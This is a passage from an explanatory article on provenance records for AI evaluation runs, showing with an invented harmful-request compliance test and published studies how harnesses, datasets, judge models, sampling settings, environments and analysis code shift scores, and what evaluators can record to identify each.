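# Provenance records for AI evaluation runs

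## What is a provenance record of an evaluation run?

A provenance record of an AI evaluation run is a stored description of how a test result was produced. An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one model under one configuration. The record covers the inputs (model version, test questions, code, settings and software environment) and the resulting answers and scores. "Run record" means the same thing here.

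Evaluation results are often reported with little more than a model name and a score. LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, attribute the gap to the use of different harnesses. A harness is the software that sends the test items to a model, collects the answers and computes the scores. Somebody who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that one team had tested a worse model.

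### From test item to score

The example from here on is an invented run, R1, in which evaluators measure how often a language model, M, complies with harmful requests. They send M 500 such requests, once each.

The requests make up the dataset. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, a dataset is typically a table with an input column and a target column. The input is the prompt, and the target is either the literal right answer or guidance for grading. One sample item tells a short story about a pair of boots and asks where they were at the beginning, with "bathtub" as the target. Although this target is a literal answer, the example code has a language model score the responses, because they are likely to be more complex than a single word. R1 has no literal right answer. A model can refuse or comply in many ways, so the target has to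 be guidance on what counts as complying.

The harness sends each request to M together with the sampling parameters, which are the settings that govern how a model generates text. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or a piece of one). Another setting caps the number of tokens in the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a small open model a set of school mathematics problems with a cap of eight tokens, and it got 0.08% of them right. With a cap of 1,024, the same model got 93.18% because it could now finish its answers. In R1, a low cap could cut M off in the preamble, before anything harmful appears, and make M look safer than it is. Evaluators do not always control these settings. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's list of changes to its programming interface, GPT-6 Astra does not support a custom temperature.

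The harness stores each answer from M. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at an item a trial and the complete record of the attempt a transcript, so R1 has 500 trials and 500 transcripts. The harness then sends each request and answer, with grading instructions, to a second language model, the judge model J, which returns a verdict of "complied" or "refused". Anthropic counts flexibility and scale among the strengths of such graders, but warns that they are non-deterministic and that evaluators need to calibrate them against human graders.

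Last comes the analysis code, which turns verdicts into a result. J marked 12 of the 500 answers as compliant, or 2.4%. Since 500 requests are only a sample of all the harmful requests that people could make, the code also computes a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.024, n = 500 and z = 1.96, this formula gives about 1.4% to 4.1%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1−p)/n), gives 1.1% to 3.7% from the same verdicts. The result therefore depends even on the last few lines of code.

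All of this code runs inside an environment image, a package of the operating system, libraries and files that the software needs. A dependency of R1 is anything other than M whose change could alter the result:

| Dependency | What R1 used | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 500 harmful requests with grading guidance | Someone rewords or replaces some requests |
| Harness | Code that sends requests and collects answers | A new version wraps each request in a different prompt |
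| Judge model | J, with its grading instructions | J's provider updates it |
| Sampling parameters | Temperature and token cap, for M and for J | A lower cap cuts answers short |
| Environment image | Operating system and libraries under the harness | A library update changes how the harness reads J's verdicts |
| Analysis code | Count of verdicts and Wilson interval | A new rule for unreadable verdicts changes the count |

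### Digests, commits and names that move

Listing the dependencies is easy. Identifying them is harder, because most of them have names that do not stay put.

The remedy, where it is available, is a digest, a short value that a hash function computes from some content. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a hash function as one that maps a string of bits of any length to a string of fixed length, and nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same output in a feasible amount of computing. According to another NIST definition, changing a single bit gives a completely different digest. In an example from the documentation for Git, which many programmers use to track changes in their code, the command hash-object takes the text "test content" and returns d670460b4b4aece5915caf5c68d12f560a9fe3e4. Anyone who repeats the command on that text gets the same 40 characters.

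A record can identify R1's dataset by its digest without including the requests, which helps if they are too dangerous to publish. Anyone who has a file of requests can still hash it and compare the result with the record to see whether it is the right file. Digests can also reveal mistakes. The sample record in Verma's book, which is explicitly illustrative, gives the digest of the chat template (the text that formats a conversation for the model) as e3b0c44298fc. Those are the first characters of the SHA-256 digest of an empty file, so in a real record they would mean that the software had hashed empty input.

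A commit is a complete snapshot of a code repository. Its identifier is a digest, so it identifies the exact state of the whole repository, just as a file's digest identifies the exact contents of the file. O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts* contrasts the identifier 9da581d910c9c4ac93557ca4859e767f5caf5169, which refers to one exact commit, with the tag Ver-1.0-Alpha, which a person might remember. If R1's record contains the harness's commit identifier, it identifies every line of the harness code except uncommitted edits.

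Names like tags and aliases are easier to read, but their owners can change what they point to. In an example from Docker, whose software builds environment images, the tag alpine:3.19 can point to version 3.19.1 of a small Linux system one day and version 3.19.4 three months later. Docker's *Image digests* recommends fetching an image by its digest instead, because the content behind a digest cannot change. A dataset folder called "latest" has the same weakness, because the evaluators could run R1 twice with the same command and send M different requests.

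A model name alone may not identify the model that was tested. OpenAI repointed its alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, so a team that tested "chat-latest" in September and again in November tested two different models. The form of a name also doesn't show whether it is fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but lists only the undated identifier gpt-6-astra. Careful studies use such aliases too. The run logs behind *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), a comparison of judge designs, contain only short names such as opus-4-6, and the researchers state that they do not know which snapshots those names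 referred to.

One partial defence is to store the served identifier, the model name that the provider returns with a response. The harness of *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of whether models can write database queries, does this for every direct call, so any mismatch with the requested name is visible in the record. *DatalogBench* also tested coding tools that return no such identifier, so for those it could record only the requested name.

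Even a fixed model name is weaker than a digest, because outsiders cannot hash the weights of a model they reach only over the internet. They have to trust the provider that the name still refers to the same weights. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but notes that changes to the surrounding infrastructure, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. An updated safety classifier in front of M would be more than a minor difference for R1, because R1 counts refusals.

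### Four uses of a record

Verma gives the run record three purposes: letting others audit the result, rerun the intended condition, and see how two runs differ. If people rely on the result as evidence for months, the record also needs to help them notice when the result has gone out of date. These purposes use much the same fields and are easy to confuse, but a record can serve one of them well and fail at another.

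A record that only describes a run can have gaps, as long as it states them. For example, the provenance table in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives digests for the three parts of the dataset. The researchers uploaded the dataset to Kaggle, a data-science platform, more than once, and matching digests show that the copies were identical. The table also lists the digest of an evaluation script as "unknown" and several software versions as "not recorded". Nobody could repeat those runs exactly from the table, but readers can see what is missing. A blank field is less helpful. In the logs of the judge comparison, the temperature field is empty for the main runs, which means the providers' defaults applied, and the researchers had not checked what those defaults were.

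Repeating a run can mean several things. With R1, a sceptic could recount the 500 stored verdicts without using a model, give M's stored answers to J again, or start over by sending all 500 requests to M. The documentation for *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how language models predict their opponents in games, similarly distinguishes between reanalysing numbers, reconstructing results from saved model checkpoints and rerunning the models.

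Only the recount is sure to give 12 again. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes how one judge model graded the same file of replies four times at temperature 0, the setting people choose when they want the same answer every time. The number of usable replies out of 100 was 57, 46, 49 and 52. The developers raised the judge's output limit for some long items along the way, which may explain part of the spread.

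Whether a run record is enough to repeat a run depends on the kind of repetition someone expects. Verma separates three kinds. Statistical reproducibility means the overall figures agree within a declared interval. Task-level reproducibility means the outcome stays within a set tolerance, though the wording may differ. Bitwise replay means every token is identical. A run record supports the first two. Bitwise replay needs a much larger bundle that includes the order and timing of requests, the state of caches and the environment image, and even that doesn't guarantee an identical result. A claim about a compliance rate needs only statistical reproducibility.

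To compare two runs, evaluators need records with the same fields filled in. Suppose they run R1's test on a second model and get 4%. They can use this score to compare the two models only if the requests, the judge and the other dependencies were the same. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations with judge models, stores digests of the judge's prompts and a digest of the sampled items that ignores their order, so a script can quickly check whether two runs used the same prompts and items. A record can lack much of the information needed to repeat a run and still show that a comparison is unfair. Batzner and colleagues keep both LLaMA scores in their database as valid results, with metadata that shows why they differ.

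A provenance record alone is not enough to tell whether a result is out of date, because it doesn't contain the current state of the things it lists. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug that degraded image understanding in its models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same. An evaluation from 24 September was still an accurate account of that day's run, but it no longer described the system that customers were using. The owner of a dated record could work this out if they also read the changelog.

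### The claim that R1 supports

Out-of-date results do the most damage when someone relies on them, usually in a safety argument. A safety argument, also called an assurance argument or safety case, is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It starts from a broad claim, such as that a company can release M to the public without unacceptable risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until concrete evidence can support each one. Evaluation results support these narrowest claims, because nobody can yet tell from a model's weights how it will respond to a harmful request. The practical way to find out is to make many such requests and count how often the model complies. The element of the argument that points to the result is called an evidence node.

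The claim above R1 is that M complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. R1 supports the claim because the upper end of the interval is 4.1%, though the margin is smaller than the headline figure of 2.4% suggests. If J had marked three more answers as compliant, for a total of 15, the upper end would have been 4.9%. With four more, it would have been 5.1%, and R1 would no longer have ruled out a rate of 5%.

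The interval also covers only sampling error. It does not reflect errors that arise because J is too lenient or because the 500 requests are unlike those that real users make. It also does not account for inconsistent verdicts from the judge. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that 18 of the 100 items did not get the same verdict in all of the last three passes. That judge was rating the quality of chat replies, and refusals are probably easier to grade, so the rate does not carry over to J. But even four changed verdicts would be 0.8% of the 500.

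## How far can a changed dependency move a result?

R1 would no longer support its claim if four more of the 500 verdicts were "complied", so a changed dependency could matter even if it moved the result by less than one percentage point.

Measuring the effect of a dependency well means changing only that dependency and repeating the run several times before and after the change, because results vary even when nothing changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds (the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent). The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points,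 two identical runs can easily differ by up to 4 points, so a team that runs an agent test once before an update and once after it can't attribute a 3-point drop to the update.

### The harness

The gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores is far too big for that kind of noise. It came to light when users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, noticed that LLaMA's scores were much lower there than in Meta's own paper. For Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the company behind the ranking ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU: the code from the test's developers, Stanford's HELM, and the harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Four of the eight show the pattern (scores in %):

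| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The questions were the same, and the prompts differed only in small ways, such as EleutherAI's harness leaving out the line that names the subject. The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer. HELM made the model generate the letter, so a model got no point if its most probable output was an unrelated word. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four full answers, letter and text together. A model can give B the highest probability of the four letters and still give the exact wording of answer B a low probability.

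The 15-point gap between LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores under different implementations is too large to be sampling noise, which would be about 3 points either way on a test of 1,000 questions and is smaller on MMLU because it has many more. The choice of implementation also changes the ranking, since LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B under two implementations and loses under the third. Adding a constant to every model's score wouldn't correct for the harness, because the same change that lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points raised GPT-NeoX 20B's by about 7.

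Here a single dependency changed in several ways. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, users blamed a tokenization fault in an older commit of EleutherAI's harness. One of them reported that a later commit raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average and brought LLaMA 65B to 63.7. Neither account separates the effects of prompt, scoring and tokenization. A record that names "EleutherAI's harness" without a commit is compatible with both of the famous scores.

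A harness can also report a different number from the same model behaviour. Batzner and colleagues give an example with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the text's length. One script counts N in tokens and another harness counts it in words. Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 from the first and 8.79 from the second, while OPT-6.7B gets 10.86 and 12.29. The total loss is identical, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference. Someone who measured a compressed Llama-2-7B in words and compared it with a published figure in tokens would think compression had badly damaged the model.

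The same researchers also reran old HELM evaluations and compared them with the official records, item by item, for three models on 14 tests. The largest discrepancy among items they could match was in a reasoning test with the model Pythia-6.9B, where every official answer was empty and scored 0. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, and the harness was set to cut answers at the first line break. In the rerun, the answers were not empty and got low scores above 0. Both runs used the same recipe. The audit trail indicates that a hosting company served the model in the official run, while the researchers ran it on their own machines, so the discrepancy probably came from how the model was served.

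Random sampling can also cause mismatches. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and local scores agreed on about 92% of the pairs. This test uses temperature 1, so answers vary between runs. If each answer has a probability p of being right, two runs agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which is about 92% when p is 0.04. The two records were not strictly alike, since the official one kept one answer per question and the local one kept five, but randomness alone would be enough to explain most of the disagreement.

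### The dataset

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. That percentage does not show how much scores changed, because some errors affect scores more than others. Clarifying a problem's wording may change no answers, whereas a wrong reference answer takes a point from every model that solves the problem. Measuring the effect on scores would require grading the same model on both versions.

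The main measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model succeeds half the time. In December 2025, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, at 289 minutes. A month later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised this to 320 minutes. The model was the same, but two dependencies had changed. METR had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, with 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 edits, and had moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect.

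Fortunately, METR also ran some models in the other combinations, which makes it possible to take the two changes apart (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not reported | 320 |

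For Claude Opus 4.5, the new harness alone lowered the estimate by 7%, and the new tasks then raised it by 19%, for a net rise of 11%.

These shifts do not exceed the noise implied by METR's published intervals. The old estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes and the new one from 170 to 729, so a shift of 31 minutes is small compared with either. METR warned in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that its tasks included too few long ones to give a trustworthy upper bound. But these intervals mostly describe how the estimate would vary if METR drew a fresh set of tasks, and that variation doesn't affect a comparison of two harnesses on the same tasks. METR therefore also compared the harnesses task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference, even though its horizon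 went from 122 minutes to 164. The horizon is apparently too unstable to reveal a harness effect of this size.

Other models' horizon estimates changed much more than Claude Opus 4.5's when both dependencies changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Because estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The two doubling times are based on somewhat different sets of models, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference.

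METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests the dataset more cleanly, by dropping the 34 publicly available tasks and recalculating the horizons from the same runs. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter near the top of the range.

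### The analysis code

METR's horizons depend just as visibly on the code that calculates them. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's code mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β until 3 March 2026, according to the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The penalty made every curve too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

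Only one dependency changed in this case. The runs and scores stayed the same, so the difference contains no sampling noise. The corrected values mostly lie within the old intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction, so the fix doesn't refute anything METR could confidently have claimed before. The correction still matters to anyone who compares two point estimates. The 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 dates from January, so it contains the mistake too.

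The strongest models' horizons are the most sensitive because METR has few tasks that are too long for these models, so the estimates depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In one check, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, so the choice of curve can matter more than the mistake did.

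### The environment

For agents, the environment is part of the test, because they install packages, run programs and can use up a machine's memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

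The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time). Fewer crashes explain only part of this rise. When the engineers allowed three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score didn't rise detectably (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because agents could now solve tasks that they couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Models that write the mathematics from scratch don't have this problem, so the limit affects which model looks better.

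Anthropic found that SWE-bench scores rose by only 1.54 points with five times the memory, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. It gives no p-value for this rise, and given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found, I would not rely much on it.

 The direction was the same across Anthropic's models, but the company had not rigorously tested models from other developers.

An environment can also change a test that involves no agent. In one HELM test, models judge whether two product listings describe the same product. The harness builds a table of candidate pairs and draws 1,000 of them with a fixed random seed, which should give the same pairs every time. Batzner and colleagues found that their rerun and the official run had no pairs in common. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling tables, had ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. The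 item numbers still matched, so comparing the runs by number would have paired answers to different questions. The two environments also had different versions of another library, numpy, but the researchers trace the change to the row order in pandas. Because the runs shared no items, they could not measure any effect on the score.

### The sampling parameters

Verma's token cap, which took one model from 0.08% to 93.18%, had a larger effect than anything above. Temperature seems to matter much less, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. With so few questions, the sampling error is about 6 points either way, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the same set-up.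 The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points.

Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting providers, keeping everything else constant, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers off below their advertised limit, so evaluators don't always get the output cap they request. Others returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, though it says the scaffold also has a very large effect on agent tests.

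### The judge

A changed judge is the most worrying possibility for R1, because J's verdicts are the result. The evidence on judges is less direct. *JudgeArena* compares judges' verdicts with the choices of people who picked the better of two answers on a public website. The comparison uses 100 English instructions and 20 models.

One of its measures is Cohen's kappa, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The other is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the 20 models in the same order as the humans. Both come with 95% intervals:

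| Judge | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b-it | 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20) | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.91) |
| gemini-3.1-flash | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.20) | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.91) |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | 0.75 (0.39 to 0.91) |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.48 (0.03 to 0.80) |

The first four judges used the same prompt and settings, so only the judge model changed. The last was trained specifically for judging, so more than one thing differs. All the kappas are low, but the task is hard. The researchers themselves reached only 0.2 when they labelled 200 instructions by hand. If chance agreement is 50%, kappas of 0.11 and 0.17 mean agreeing with people 55.5% and 58.5% of the time. The intervals of gpt-5.4-nano and gemma-4-31b-it only just touch, so that difference is probably real. The intervals for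 the rank correlations overlap too much to show which judge ranks models best.

The prompt seems to have mattered less than the judge model. When gemini-3.1-flash used the prompt from another benchmark, its kappa fell from 0.17 to 0.16, and a similar swap left gpt-5.4-nano's kappa at 0.11.

None of these figures measures how much a tested model's score changes when someone replaces the judge. Two judges can agree with humans equally often but make opposite mistakes, one being too lenient and the other too strict. For R1, whether the claim holds would depend on which kind of mistake the judge makes.

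### Which effects are well established

The evidence is strongest for the harness, the token cap and the analysis code, and weakest for temperature. For the first three, the effect was large and little else in the comparison could explain it. The evidence on the environment is good for agents, though much of it comes from one company's experiments on its own models. For a question-and-answer test like R1, the pandas case shows that a library can silently replace the items, but not that this changes the score. Changes to the dataset clearly matter, but the size of the effect depends so much on the model that no general figure would be useful.

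The choice of judge could easily matter most to R1, but nothing here measures its effect directly. R1's evaluators could measure it with little work by giving M's 500 saved answers to a second judge with the same instructions and counting again. If the second judge marks 16 as compliant, the measured rate is still only 3.2%, but the upper end of the 95% interval is 5.1%. R1's results would then rule out a rate of 5% under one judge but not the other.

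## What should be recorded about each dependency?

A good identifier changes whenever the dependency changes and only then, but few identifiers meet both conditions. For example, a provider can alter a model without changing its name, and a file's digest can change even though the data inside are the same. For each dependency, evaluators can record a minimum with almost no effort, and a stronger record is worth the extra work if people will rely on the result for months.

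| Dependency | Minimum | Stronger | What the stronger version still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, tested or judging | Name requested, name served, host, time of each call | Also token counts and answers to some fixed probe questions | Small changes behind an unchanged name |
| Model on the evaluators' own machines | Repository and commit | Digests of all model files, plus the software and number format that ran them | Run-time conditions, such as which requests the machine processed together |
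| Grading | Digest of the grading prompt | Also the code that reads the verdict, and what the judge was shown | Whether the verdicts are right |
| Dataset | Name and fixed revision | Digest of the content, plus item identifiers in the order sent | Whether the items are any good |
| Code | Commit, and whether there were uncommitted edits | Also the edits themselves and the version of every package | System software outside the packages |
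| Sampling | Every value sent | Values after defaults, seeds, and how many answers hit the token cap | Whether the host applied the values |
| Environment | Image digest | Also hardware, resource limits and network rules | Load on shared machines, changes in outside services |

Most of these fields appear in one of two existing designs. *JudgeArena* writes a metadata file for every run. Verma's run record is a written specification with an illustrative example but no software implementation, and it covers the system that runs the model in more detail.

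### Hosted models

Evaluators can't hash the weights of a hosted model, so they must identify it by name, date and behaviour. The harness should store the model identifier the provider returns for every call. *DatalogBench* compared DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning mode on and off, in 3,264 calls. Every call requested deepseek-v4-flash and came back labelled deepseek-flash. Reasoning tokens appeared in all 1,632 calls with the mode on and in none of the others. The researchers could therefore show that they had compared two modes of one model, assuming the provider's label is accurate.

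That label is less specific than the name they requested, and many providers return none. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of language models that imitate users, checked eight models' responses for a version string and found one for only two models. For the other six, the best available record is the requested name and the period of access. Six of the models later became unavailable through their original hosts. The researchers switched hosts and did not attribute any difference from the old results to a change in the model, which is why the host needs its own field.

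The time of each call matters because a model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, one model was still available under the same identifier and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium was about four fifths of its original size. Facchini separates version drift, where the model stays the same but the provider changes its safety filters, infrastructure or default settings, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the identifier. A served identifier can reveal product drift if the provider updates it, but it can't reveal version drift. A date doesn't reveal either by itself, but readers can use it to work out which of the provider's later announcements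 might apply to the run.

Testing a model's behaviour is a stronger check. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers, and found four hosted models that did not match the claimed model in any of three runs. One was offered as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers, its description of itself and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) all pointed to Gemma 4. In another mismatch, a model offered as Kimi K2.5 answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2, but the real K2.5 does the same with reasoning switched off, which could innocently explain the result. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the host about the model, but doesn't prove substitution.

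Token counts are even easier to record, because providers usually return them for billing. The count depends on the tokenizer and on any text the provider adds. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check based on token counts that detects system prompts (standing instructions to the model) inserted by a provider. But token counts can't distinguish between models that share a tokenizer and a template, as successive releases from one developer often do.

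### Models on the evaluators' own machines

With open weights, evaluators can hash everything, but they have to hash the files that the software loaded. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, the researchers chose Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and loaded it through a library called Unsloth. The log shows that Unsloth instead fetched its own copy, with the weights already compressed to 4 bits each. Recording the weights as "4-bit" is also imprecise, because Unsloth left parts of five layers and the separate output module uncompressed in Qwen2.5-3B but made no such exceptions in Gemma-2-2B.

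Verma asks for fixed revisions of the weights and the tokenizer, and a digest of the chat template. Each needs its own field because a new template changes the model's input without changing the weights.

The record should also include the inference engine, the software that runs the weights to produce text. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026) that changed only the engine and kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware fixed. One model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. R1 uses plain requests, so the effect on it could be smaller, but even a small change could matter because its measured rate is only 2.4%. Some of the differences in the survey came from default settings that an evaluator could have corrected,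 so the record should include the engine's configuration as well as its name and version. If M is hosted, R1's evaluators can't see any of these details.

### The judge's prompt and parser

Everything above applies to J as well as M, but the record for J should also show how it graded. *JudgeArena* keeps separate digests for the judge's system prompt and for the template into which it inserts the answers. A digest only shows that something changed, so evaluators should also keep the text, which takes up almost no space.

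The parser, the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, is easier to forget. Verma scored one fixed set of answers to mathematics problems using three different rules for finding the final answer in the text, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. R1's parser only has to find "complied" or "refused", but J might write that M refused at first and then complied. A parser that takes the first match and one that takes the last would count M's answer in opposite ways, and four such answers would be enough to invalidate R1's claim.

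Some judges return numbers, which the code then converts. *JudgeArena*'s default judge gives each of two answers a score from 0 to 10, and the probability that the second is better is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s₂ − s₁)))

with β = 0.3. Scores of 6 and 8 give a probability of 0.65. With β = 1 the same scores would give 0.88, although neither the judge nor its prompt had changed. If a constant like β sits in the code, the commit covers it. If users can set it, the record has to list it.

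The record should also show what the judge was given to read. In one set of 33,656 comparisons, *JudgeArena* removed visible reasoning from answers 12,663 times before passing them to the judge, and it clipped answers for length in 164 judge prompts. Both settings were deliberate. In R1, a harness that strips M's reasoning would hide from the judge any harmful instructions that M wrote there but left out of its final reply. Evaluators could reasonably count or ignore those instructions, but the record has to show which they did.

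### Datasets

The minimum is a name and a fixed revision. The obvious improvement is a digest of the file, but a file's digest depends on its exact bytes, and the same data can have many byte representations. These two lines hold the same item:

```json
{"id": 17, "text": "first request"}
{"text": "first request", "id": 17}
```

Two lines can load as the same request but have different digests. Two copies of a table also have different digests if their rows are in a different order, or if one uses Windows line endings and the other uses Unix. Each of these mismatches is a false alarm, and people who get enough false alarms stop investigating mismatches.

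An order-insensitive digest avoids most of them. First, the code writes every row in one canonical form, for example as JSON with the keys in alphabetical order and fixed spacing. Second, it hashes each row separately. Third, it sorts the row digests and hashes the sorted list:

D = H(sort(H(r₁), H(r₂), …, H(rₙ)))

Here H is the hash function and r₁ to rₙ are the rows. Because of the sort, D doesn't depend on row order, but editing one word changes that row's digest and therefore D.

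| Change to the dataset | Digest of the file | Order-insensitive digest |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps two rows | Changes | Stays the same |
| Someone saves the JSON file as CSV | Changes | Stays the same, if both load to the same values |
| Someone rewords one request | Changes | Changes |
| Someone adds a second copy of a row | Changes | Changes |

The last line depends on the code keeping duplicates when it sorts. *A Deterministic Forensic Preprocessing Framework for Heterogeneous Network Datasets* (2026), a paper on evidence from computer networks, gets a stable digest in a similar way. It sorts the field names within each record and, where the input order can vary, suggests sorting the records by a fixed key such as a timestamp before hashing.

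*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), a paper on checking the integrity of shared data, discusses two weaknesses of this method. First, the digest can't detect a reordering that matters, such as shuffled turns in a conversation. Storing the position as a field in each row fixes this by making it part of the content. Second, if the code that produces the canonical form drops a field or silently skips rows, two different datasets can get the same digest. For example, if R1's code converted all text to lower case before hashing, the digest would not distinguish a jailbreak that relies on odd capitalisation from the plain request. The record therefore also needs the version of the canonicalising code.

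The record should include a digest of the items' content, because their identifiers can stay the same when the content changes. *JudgeArena*'s digest of the sampled items covers only their positions in the benchmark's list, and its published list of fields has no digest of the instructions' text. In the HELM rerun where a new version of pandas reordered the table, the item numbers matched but the product pairs were all different, so a digest of the numbers would have matched too.

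A content digest can't replace the identifiers either, because exact copies share a digest. *Ampe-DB* (2026), a dataset of videos of a Ghanaian children's game, has 637 clips with unique identifiers but only 557 distinct SHA-256 digests. The researchers kept the copies but never split identical clips between the training and test data. If R1's 500 identifiers covered only 420 distinct requests, its interval would be too narrow, because the Wilson formula assumes 500 separate draws.

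Verma also wants the order in which the harness sent the items, which is easy to record as a list of identifiers. R1 sends each request on its own, so in principle the order shouldn't affect the answers, but an investigator who suspects it did will need the list.

### Code

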